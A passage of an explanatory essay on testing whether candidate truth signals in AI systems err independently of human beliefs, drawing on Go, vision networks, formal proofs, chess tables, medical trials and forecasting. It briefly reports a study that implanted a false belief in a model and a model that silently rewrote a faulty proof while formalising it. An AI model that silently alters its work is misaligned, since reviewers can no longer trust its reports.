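The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, but it played worse. AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. DeepMind (2017), which built the program, also reports that after three days AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version that had defeated a champion, by 100 games to 0.

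According to the paper's text, the network trained on human games also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the paper's table of errors shows the opposite. If the table is right, the self-play network was worse at predicting what professionals do but better at predicting who wins. Even then, the human-trained network was at a disadvantage because of the low weight on the first term.

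The gap of about five percentage points is small. The self-play network was trained without human games, but its first choice was the professional's move about half the time, on a board with 361 points. The larger and stronger version matched professionals slightly more often. This is probably because professionals usually play good moves. The network could not have copied those moves, so its agreement is evidence that they are good.

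These percentages don't estimate f. Estimating f would require positions in which professionals confidently choose a losing move. Training on human games rewards a network for choosing such a move, while self-play penalises the move whenever the search finds a better one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences but later favoured variations that professionals had not known.

Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge that remained in AlphaGo Zero, including the rules, a scoring method, the grid and the board's symmetries. None of this favors one strategy over another. A system that starts from human games can also surpass human players. AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and then improved through self-play, beat leading professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the human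 games may not explain the whole difference. Later training on wins and losses can correct a mistake learned from human games, whereas training to predict more human text provides no such correction.

### Image networks and people fail on different pictures

Researchers can check whether networks and people misclassify the same pictures, even though pictures have no equivalent of the rules of Go. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency, or κ. It has the same form as CAPA, the measure of similarity between language models, but it counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If both observers are right 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 0.84 gives κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68)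 = 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that if two observers are equally accurate, and one sometimes copies the other and otherwise responds independently, κ is the probability of copying.

In the 2020 experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". One set of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another:

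| Pair | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50, a later standard network, and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The two networks were far more like each other than either was like a person. All these networks had learned from photographs labeled by people, so training on human labels is not enough to make a network err as people do on unusual pictures.

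A second network adds less information if its errors match the first network's, even if those errors differ from people's. Suppose an image network has f = e = 0.2, like the eleventh candidate in the odds example, and people are again wrong on 10% of questions. When the network agrees with people, the chance that they are wrong falls to 2.7%. If a second, independent network with the same rates also agrees, the chance falls to 0.7%. But if the second network copies the first with probability 0.711 and otherwise answers independently, its agreement lowers the chance only to 2.2%.

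Part of the gap between networks and people comes from differences in accuracy. When the experimenters reduced objects to black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies must disagree on at least 21% of pictures, so κ cannot exceed 0.56 even if the network fails on every picture that people get wrong. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger set of experiments and found that people still resembled each other more than models resembled people, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise.

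*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports those experiments, which compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Some of the networks had learned without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of the same photograph. They still made much the same errors as networks that had learned with labels. For one family of label-free networks, the researchers also trained networks with labels on the same alterations, such as cropping and colour changes, and these behaved the same way on distorted pictures. Removing the labels therefore removes one way for human beliefs to enter a network, but it does not make networks' errors independent of each other.

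A low κ with people is encouraging but does not establish a low f. Someone who misidentifies a distorted picture after a fifth of a second isn't expressing a settled belief. The pictures can also mislead people and networks in the same way. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) counted how often two observers chose the same wrong category when both were wrong. On mildly distorted pictures, several models matched people's wrong choices almost as often as people matched each other's. They suggest that some distortions make an object look like a particular other object to both people and networks.

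Some misconceptions come from observation itself. People believed that the Sun circles the Earth partly because it appears to cross the sky. For a network trained on video filmed from the ground, the easiest way to predict the next frame would also be to represent a moving Sun and a stationary Earth, so it could repeat the misconception without any contact with human belief. Training on something other than language therefore helps most with mistakes that spread through writing, and least with mistakes that anyone would tend to make from the same observations.

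### Whether captions make errors more human-like

Many image systems also learn from text. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions. Xu and colleagues compared models of this kind with two types of image-only network, convolutional networks and the newer vision transformers. They ranked distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy, and excluded those so severe that people could only guess. On mild distortions, convolutional networks and caption-trained models made the most human-like errors. On severe distortions, the errors of caption-trained models were about as human-like as those of vision transformers, and more human-like than those of convolutional networks. Only caption-trained models did well in both ranges, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

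Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In the reanalysis by Klein and colleagues, a CLIP-trained network had the highest error consistency with people. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions, was the most human-like model. It was closer to people than to ordinary classification networks, which formed a separate cluster.

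None of these results isolates the effect of language. Imagen learned from text, but it also differs from ordinary classifiers in that it generates pictures. CLIP learned from far more pictures than a standard network, and Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that larger training sets often made errors more human-like even without captions. A better test would be to train two identical networks on the same pictures, one with captions and one without. Captions probably make errors somewhat more human-like, but the size of the effect is not yet known.

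Models' errors still differ greatly from people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and a range of vision models. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that models that take both pictures and text had clearly different error patterns from people on chart-reading tests.

### Convergence on the world or on human data

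*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that pictures and text are both partial records of one world, and that separately trained networks converge on a shared statistical model of that world as they grow and learn more tasks. One proposed reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. If networks do converge in this way, agreement between an image network and a language model would be good evidence of truth.

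The main evidence from comparing pictures with text came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten others with the most similar activations in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists tended to overlap with those of vision models.

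Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that this test detects only rough similarity. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135, or about 1.4 of the ten neighbours, with a set of 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. The small set might contain very few pictures of cars, so when given one of them, both models pick the others. In the large set, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Two vision models, by contrast, continued to agree as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that models trained on pictures and models trained on text learn the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that overlap increases as language models improve, but levels off for recent ones.

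*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) suggests that these measurements overstate how similar networks are. When the researchers paired each picture with the wrong caption, some measures still showed similarity, especially for networks with many activations per layer. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and keeping the best score inflated the results further. After the researchers corrected for both effects, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched to some extent in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

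Similar activations are not a sign of correct answers either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems using CKA, a similarity score. It averaged 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. The same pattern appeared on TruthfulQA, but it reversed for maths. Network size can inflate CKA, and untrained networks scored higher than trained ones in a separate comparison. But a measure based on neighbours also found more similarity on the hard problems, so flaws in CKA don't fully explain the pattern. Similarity in how two models represent a question is therefore poor evidence that they represent the truth about it.

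The similarity that survives these tests could come from the world or from people. Cats resemble each other more than they resemble cars, and any network that learned from enough pictures would probably pick this up. But people also chose what to photograph, how to frame it and what caption to write. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's representations were closer to those of language models than other vision models' were, and that further training CLIP to classify photographs reduced this similarity. This suggests that learning from human descriptions accounts for some of the similarity.

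Training without text or human photographs could help separate the two causes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, moved partway towards this by training networks to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. The networks received their visual input from different image models. Those that used vision transformers grew more alike as they learned to predict the same environment, while one that used a convolutional network did not. This is some evidence that a shared environment can produce similar representations without shared descriptions. But the image models had already learned from human photographs, and one of them from captions. People also wrote the simulations, so an error in the simulated physics would affect every network.

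Even when the real world causes two systems to converge, they may converge on something false. Europeans long classified whales as fish, and an image network might also group whales with sharks because both are streamlined and appear in water. A language model trained on old books would agree with the image network without either having copied the other, and both would be wrong about the biology.

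### Tying a feature to a statement

A network trained only on pictures or sensor readings has no sentences to label true or false. To judge a statement with one of its features, someone has to specify which values of the feature mean the statement is true. The rules of Go do this for "Black is winning", which means that Black will have the higher score if both sides play well, but most statements have no such rules.

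The usual solution is to learn the connection from examples. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map from a vision model's activations to a language model's input was enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Researchers fit such a map using pictures and descriptions written by people. The map can therefore be a human simulator, like the reporter Christiano and colleagues described, and produce what a person would write about the picture instead of translating what the vision model represents.

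Suppose a feature of an image network has f = e = 0.1, and people are wrong on 10% of questions. When the feature agrees with the human answer, the chance that the answer is wrong should fall to 1.2%. But suppose that on a random 30% of questions, the map ignores the feature and gives the human answer. Then f rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the chance of error falls only to 4.2%. The map causes this loss, even though the image network is as independent of human belief as before.

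One could try to match pictures with text without any paired examples. This would work if the similarities among a vision model's activations had the same pattern as those among a language model's. Koepke and colleagues note that such methods have worked only in restricted settings, such as sets with 100 categories. In their own results, the models share broad categories but not finer structure, which suggests that going further will be hard. Broad categories might be enough to identify which pictures the word "car" refers to, but a specific disputed claim about cars depends on the finer structure.

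The aether shows how much theory the connection can require. Suppose researchers train a network on readings from Michelson and Morley's apparatus, which compared the speed of light in two perpendicular directions. The network correctly predicts that turning the apparatus makes almost no difference. To turn this prediction into a vote on whether the aether exists, someone must say what the readings would be if it did. Most physicists in 1887 would have expected a clear difference, so on their theory the prediction counts as a vote for "false". But George FitzGerald suggested in 1889 that objects shrink slightly as they move through the aether, which would hide the effect. With his theory as the connection, the same readings are compatible with an aether, so the prediction yields no vote either way.

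A network of this kind is most useful for statements close to its own data, such as "the reading will change when the apparatus turns". The connection then requires only a description of the apparatus and the scale, and a laboratory test can check the answer. The connection requires more human theory as statements get further from the readings.

### When text overrides the picture

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text and already connects the two, so it is easy to ask it about a picture. But it can answer from what it learned from text instead of from the picture. If asked how many legs a dog has in a photograph edited to show five, it might answer "four" because dogs nearly always have four legs in the text it learned from. Its answer would then seem to be based on the picture, even though it came from the same source as a language model's.

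Xu and colleagues suggest a milder form of this influence, in which knowledge from language may steer models trained with captions towards the same wrong guesses that people make about distorted pictures. This remains uncertain, because vision transformers trained without captions caught up with the caption-trained models on severe distortions. If language simply filled in what the picture lacked, one might expect the caption-trained models' advantage to grow as the pictures got worse.

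Edited pictures allow a direct measurement of the ratio f/(1 − e). Suppose a model answers "four legs" for 80 of 100 pictures of dogs edited to have five legs, and for 98 of 100 unedited pictures. The expected answer is false for the first set and true for the second, so the ratio is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If 10% of the pictures in actual use were unusual in this way, the model's agreement with the expected answer would lower the chance that this answer is wrong only from 10% to 8.3%. Researchers should also ask the same questions without the pictures, because unchanged answers would mean that the model's vision contributed nothing to them.

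## Checking a claim by its consequences

The candidates so far all come from trained networks, which may have absorbed a misconception from their data or from the people who labelled it. We can test some claims without these networks by working out something that must happen if the claim is true and checking whether it does. Such a check labels a claim true or false, so it is also a candidate, with its own f and e. Its f can be very low, because a proof checker or a thermometer works the same way whatever people believe. But people or models still decide what to check and how to interpret the result.

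| Check | What produces the verdict | Where opinion enters before it | Where opinion enters after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that tests every step against fixed rules | Translating the claim into a formal statement | Deciding what the theorem means for the original question |
| Exhaustive computation | A list of every possible case | Choosing the rules and what counts as a case | Summarising the cases in a sentence |
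| Running a program | Its output for particular inputs | Choosing the inputs and the expected outputs | Generalising to other inputs |
| Physical experiment | Readings on an instrument | Deriving a prediction, designing and calibrating the apparatus | Discarding suspect readings and interpreting the rest |

### Two bishops against a knight

In one chess ending, White has a king and two bishops, and Black has a king and a knight. Experts long thought that Black could draw, partly because of a position in which the knight and king shelter near a corner. The Spectator's *Brace of bishops* recalls that chess theorists still considered the ending a draw in 1975. But by 1981, Jonathan Speelman's book on endings listed the sheltered position as unresolved but "probably a draw", according to a programmer's note in NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*.

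Practical results could not settle the matter. Mikhail Botvinnik resigned with the knight against Mikhail Tal in their 1961 world championship match, but a defender can lose a drawn position by making mistakes. What settled it was retrograde analysis, in which a computer works backwards from checkmate:

1. List every arrangement of the five pieces, with either side to move. There are at most 2 × 64⁵, or about 2.1 billion.
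2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate as won for White. Smaller tables, computed in the same way, cover the positions that arise after a capture.
3. If White is to move, mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked.
4. If Black is to move, mark a position as won for White if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a position already marked.
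5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new marks appear. White cannot force a win from any position left unmarked.

The tables showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. White wins in 45 moves from the position that experts had considered drawn for over a hundred years.

These steps depend on the choice of rules, but not on anyone's assessment of a position. Under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This ending has no pawns, so if the winning side needs 66 moves to capture the knight, the game is a draw in an ordinary tournament. According to The Spectator, the game's governing body responded by allowing 75 moves. Whether such a position is "won" therefore depends on a rule that people have to choose.

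The tables confirmed some of what experts believed. In 1847 Howard Staunton correctly judged that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, and that a bishop and two knights normally don't. The correction about two bishops against a knight was slow to reach some books. Reuben Fine's 1941 manual had a rule that a player without pawns must be at least a rook ahead to force mate, with two exceptions that did not include this ending. The revised edition of 2003 repeated the rule about twenty years after computers had corrected it, so a model trained on that edition would have learned the mistake.

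### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A formal proof can settle a claim about infinitely many cases, which no table can list. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a claim of this kind about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges in the shortest path between its two most distant corners. A cube, for example, has d = 3 dimensions, n = 6 sides and a diameter of 3.

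The diameter matters for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough nutrients. The limits enclose a polytope, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, walks along its edges from corner to corner. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recounts that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, and attention then moved to the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, bounds the diameter of every polytope.

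In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the weaker conjecture is also false. The proof has a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check each step. The program only has to check the argument, not list the counterexample's corners. Listing them would be impossible because, by Huiberts's account, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

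This result did not correct a shared belief, because researchers had no settled view of the conjecture. According to Huiberts, some had expected it to be true and others false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. The questions in Burns's confidence test were also ones on which people had no settled view.

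The Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to a corrected belief. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve this problem grows exponentially with n. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that it had long been assumed true when OpenAI published a disproof in October 2026. However, The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* describes one leading researcher, Ryan Williams, as a longtime sceptic and another, Ramamohan Paturi, as surprised. Researchers can also build on an assumption without being confident that it is true.

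Expert opinion can also affect which claims anyone tries to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a grid-like arrangement of points comes close to maximising the number of pairs exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found a better arrangement in 2026. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that to look for one, a person would have had to bet that Erdős was wrong. The GitHub user plby has published a Lean version of the disproof in *Erdos90*.

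The models that found these disproofs had learned from human writing, including papers that took the opposite view. A proof checker makes this influence much less of a problem. Even a model that usually follows expert opinion can search for a disproof when asked, and the checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the argument.

### From the intended claim to the formal statement

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It can't establish that the statement means what people intended. Compare two sentences:

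- Some polynomial limits the diameter of every polytope.
- For every polytope, some polynomial limits its diameter.

The first is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is false. The second is trivially true, since the constant polynomial 7 bounds the diameter of any polytope with diameter 7. Someone who wrote the second in Lean by mistake could get a valid proof of the wrong claim. Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because subtraction there must return a natural number.

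So a person or a model has to read the statement and its definitions. On a public leaderboard run by Lean, reviewers examine each new problem and software verifies the solutions. There can be far less to read than the full proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release with twelve main formal statements and 249 pages of mathematics. The release was labelled "agent-reviewed", so at that stage AI agents had apparently checked that the statements matched the paper.

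A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, the model silently replaced the argument with a correct one. They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five.

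This second gap matters much less than the first for deciding whether a claim is true. If the formal statement is right, a valid proof of it settles the claim, even if the written argument contains errors. The formal version may also prove less than the paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof about 3-SAT establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time, which is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Bastounis and his co-authors argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No method would then work in every case, but a mathematician can still read twelve statements and check them.

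With some claims there is hardly anything to translate. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerned maps that turn three numbers into three others using polynomials (or any other number of variables). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if it is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* tells how Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 refuted it in July 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces their map, which sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

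- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand.

Even a perfectly translated theorem may not answer the question someone cares about. The Hirsch result, for example, doesn't show that the simplex method is slow, though that would be a natural conclusion. Huiberts points out that practical versions use tricks the polytope model leaves out, and that slightly perturbing the limits is enough to give a version that provably runs in polynomial time.

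### Running a program

Running a program tests a claim about what the program does, but only for the inputs we try. Binary search, for example, finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. For decades programmers calculated the middle as (low + high)/2, and a well-known textbook included a proof that the method works. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version in Java's standard library, which had been there for about nine years, fails on very long lists.

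Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap around to negative numbers. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, their sum comes out as −794,967,296, and the program crashes when it looks for an entry at a negative position. A single run exposes the error if the list is long enough, so the length of the test lists matters more than the number of runs. The textbook proof was valid for ideal whole numbers, which have no upper limit, so it too had a gap between the formal claim and the intended one.

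A mistaken belief can also affect a test's expected output. Suppose a model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It writes a calendar program and a test that expects 29 February 1900 to exist. The program passes because it and the test rely on the same mistaken rule. Old newspapers would provide a better test, because the issue after Wednesday 28 February 1900 is dated Thursday 1 March.

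### Experiments and medical reversals

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They also knew that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

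The verdict depended on the researchers' decision to count deaths. If they had counted extra heartbeats, the same patients would have provided excellent evidence that the drugs worked. Researchers also rely on opinion when they choose the patients, the dose, the length of the study and how large a difference is convincing. But once the trial has begun, the number of deaths doesn't depend on what doctors expect.

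Medicine has many such corrections. Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, went through ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 363 that tested an established practice:

| Result | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The practice was no better than a simpler or earlier alternative, or worse | 146 | 40% |
| The practice held up | 138 | 38% |
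| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The 40% figure can't be extended to all medical practice, and still less to human beliefs in general. Researchers rarely spend years testing a practice that nobody doubts, and a leading journal has reason to prefer surprising results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 practices don't work, and researchers are six times as likely to test one of those as one that works. If they test 200 of the 1,000 that don't work and 300 of the 9,000 that do, 40% of the tested practices will fail, although only 10% of all practices are wrong.

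The review also counts practices, which do not always reflect confident beliefs. A doctor may use a treatment because it is customary or because nothing better is available. A single trial can also be wrong, so some of the 146 practices may work. The review is good evidence that experts can hold many mistaken views at once and that experiments can expose them, but it does not measure the share of human answers that are false, which is required to apply the odds rule.

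### A reading and the fact it measures

In 2011 physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, recorded particles called neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The claim that neutrinos travel faster than light was an inference from that recorded time, and it relied on the distance, the synchronisation of two clocks and the delay in every cable. The main cause of the early reading was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

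The physicists looked for a fault because hardly anyone believed the result. A loose cable that produced the expected arrival time would probably have gone unnoticed. Human beliefs can therefore also affect an experiment by influencing which results people check, and the consequences can be surprisingly serious.

Suppose an instrument has f = e = 0.1, and people are again wrong on 10% of questions. The experimenters repeat a measurement only when it contradicts the accepted answer, and then keep the second verdict, which errs independently:

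| | f | e | Wrong verdicts overall | Chance of error after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first reading | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.2% |
| Repeat only surprising readings | 0.19 | 0.01 | 2.8% | 2.1% |

When the accepted answer is false, the instrument wrongly supports it 10% of the time on the first reading. Another 9% of the time, a wrong second reading replaces a correct first one. Repeating only the surprising readings makes the experiment more accurate overall, but its agreement with people becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Repeating readings at random would avoid this bias.

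### Imagined consequences

Asking a model what would follow from a claim is much easier than finding out by experiment. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. Asked to test this belief, the model might predict that a cake baked at 350°F for the usual time will be raw in the middle, and then judge the prediction correct, although a real cake would be cooked through. Both the prediction and the judgement would draw on the implanted belief, which mostly survived when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles.

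Imagined consequences can still be useful when a belief conflicts with something else the model has learned. Galileo used them against the doctrine that heavier objects fall faster. If the doctrine were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo could therefore show without an experiment that the doctrine contradicts itself.

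The argument works because it needs only the doctrine and the fact that two stones weigh more than one. The belief that cakes bake at 450°F leads to no such contradiction. A cook who held this belief could plan every meal consistently and discover the mistake only by baking. Reasoning can expose a belief that conflicts with itself or with other knowledge, but exposing a consistent mistake takes a result that the reasoner did not supply, such as how the cake turns out.

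### Which claims have no such check

Many claims have no decisive check. No experiment can recover the exact words of a private conversation in 1650. A trial of how childhood diet affects old age would take a lifetime, and a trial that made people smoke would be unethical. People may disagree about what would count as a test of a value judgement. Two theories can also predict the same readings, as happened once the aether theory included FitzGerald's proposal that moving objects shrink.

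Other claims have a check that is too hard to carry out. Each piece added to a chess table can multiply the number of positions by nearly 64, so seven pieces give up to 8.8 trillion arrangements, and a table for all 32 pieces would be too large to build. A formal proof can settle a claim only if someone finds it, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the claim is false.

Candidates from networks can help us decide which answers to check when we can't check them all. In the earlier example with eleven candidates, checking 100 of the 1,000 answers at random would find about 10 misconceptions, while checking 100 of those that the eleventh candidate disputed would find about 31. But the undisputed answers include 20 misconceptions, so it's worth checking some of those too.

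The misconceptions that survive are likely to be concentrated among claims that are hard to check. Anyone with an oven can correct a false belief about baking temperatures in an afternoon, but a false belief about childhood diet could last for generations. The error rate may therefore be lower among answers we can check than among those we can't.

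## Predicting outcomes that are later observed

Predictions can test a candidate truth feature as a whole, whereas proofs and experiments test one claim at a time. Researchers record the candidate's predictions about things nobody can know yet, such as next month's rainfall or the result of an unfinished experiment, and score them against the outcomes. If the candidate does well, they trust it on questions that will never be resolved, such as what two people said in private in 1650.

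Predicting outcomes that are later observed avoids the problem of published corrections, because nobody can publish the result of an event before it happens. If people confidently expect the wrong result, there is no debunking article for a candidate feature to match.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a candidate gives a probability of 0.8 to a flood that happens and 0.3 to a strike that doesn't. Its squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.065. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

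The score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

A good Brier score doesn't show that a candidate is independent of human belief, because an exact copy of a good human forecast scores just as well. Write c for the candidate's probability and h for people's. On a single question,

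candidate's score − people's score = (c − h)(c + h − 2o)

If c = h, the difference is zero whatever the outcome, so only questions on which the two forecasts differ can show whether the candidate predicts better than people.

### What fifty disagreements can settle

Suppose we compare a candidate truth feature's answers to 1,000 yes/no questions about the future with people's answers. The answers differ on 50 questions, and people turn out to be wrong on 100 of the 1,000. Wherever the two answers differ, exactly one is right.

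If the candidate is right on 35 of the 50, it avoided 35 of the 100 human mistakes and repeated the other 65, so f = 0.65. It was wrong on 15 of the 900 questions that people got right, so e is about 0.017. Other results give other rates:

| Disagreements on which the candidate is right | f | e | Chance of error when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.95 | 0.050 | 10.0% |
| 25 of 50 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 7.9% |
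| 35 of 50 | 0.65 | 0.017 | 6.8% |
| 50 of 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.3% |

The first row matches the ten candidates in the odds example, which give the human answer 95% of the time whether or not it is true. A candidate that adds no information beyond the human answer is therefore right in about 10% of the cases where it disagrees with that answer, not 50%.

Fifty cases are plenty to distinguish 35 correct answers from 5. The 95% interval for 35 out of 50 runs from 56% to 81%, so we could also conclude that the candidate is better than people where they disagree. A smaller advantage is much harder to detect. The candidate would need at least 33 correct answers to show that it beats people by the usual 5% standard, and a candidate with a true accuracy of 60% would get that many only 24% of the time. Detecting such a candidate reliably takes about 200 disagreements, or 4,000 outcomes.

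Fifty cases are also too few to show which subjects a candidate is good at. If 10 of them concern medicine and the candidate is right on 7, the interval for its accuracy on medicine runs from 40% to 89%. These calculations assume that the disagreements concern separate events, rather than many aspects of one event such as an election.

Chance further complicates the count. If people give a probability of 90% to each of 1,000 events and 100 of them don't happen, those 100 count as wrong answers even though people may have made no mistake. An ideal forecaster might also have answered "yes" every time, which would give it an f of 1. A high f on resolved outcomes is therefore only weak evidence that a feature copies human belief, although a low f is good evidence that it doesn't depend on human belief.

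Repeating an event would show how much of its outcome is due to chance. Nobody can rerun an election, but *TasteVal* (2026) ran 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The variation between runs limits how accurately anyone could predict the results.

### Who records the outcome

An outcome is only as independent of human belief as the record of it.

| Recorded by | Example | How belief can affect the record |
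|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Rainfall at a weather station | Calibration, and the choice of readings to discard |
| Official count | Deaths from a particular cause | Definitions, and officials' classification of each case |
| Human judgment | Survey answers, a jury's verdict, a market price | The judgment is the outcome |

A candidate that models human opinion can perfectly predict outcomes that are themselves human opinions. For example, it can predict whether most South Koreans in next year's survey will say that a running fan can kill someone sleeping, without any information about what fans do. An official count of fan deaths is only a partly better test, because doctors who believe fans can kill may list them as the cause on death certificates.

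Accurate information can make models worse at predicting opinions. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested how well models predict what people in 125 countries believe about other people's support. GPT and Gemini did worse when the prompt included people's actual willingness to contribute, because they gave it too much weight.

In 1882, a human-belief feature would have correctly predicted that physics textbooks would still teach the aether in 1885, but it would have wrongly predicted the result of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment. The feature would have scored very well on a test made up of questions about textbooks.

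### Spiro's comparison of models and people

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used resolved outcomes to study whether language models share errors with each other and with people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The models' errors, defined as the forecast minus the outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and Spiro concludes that the three behave almost like a single model.

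This measure produces a high correlation even when two forecasters have nothing in common. If an event happens, every forecast below 1 has a negative error, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0 has a positive error. The two forecasters therefore err in the same direction on every question.

Suppose that two forecasters' probabilities each have a variance of 0.05 and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. If 40% of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each forecaster's errors then have a variance of 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29. The two sets of errors have a covariance of 0.24, because the outcome is the only thing they share:

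correlation = 0.24 / (0.05 + 0.24) = 0.83

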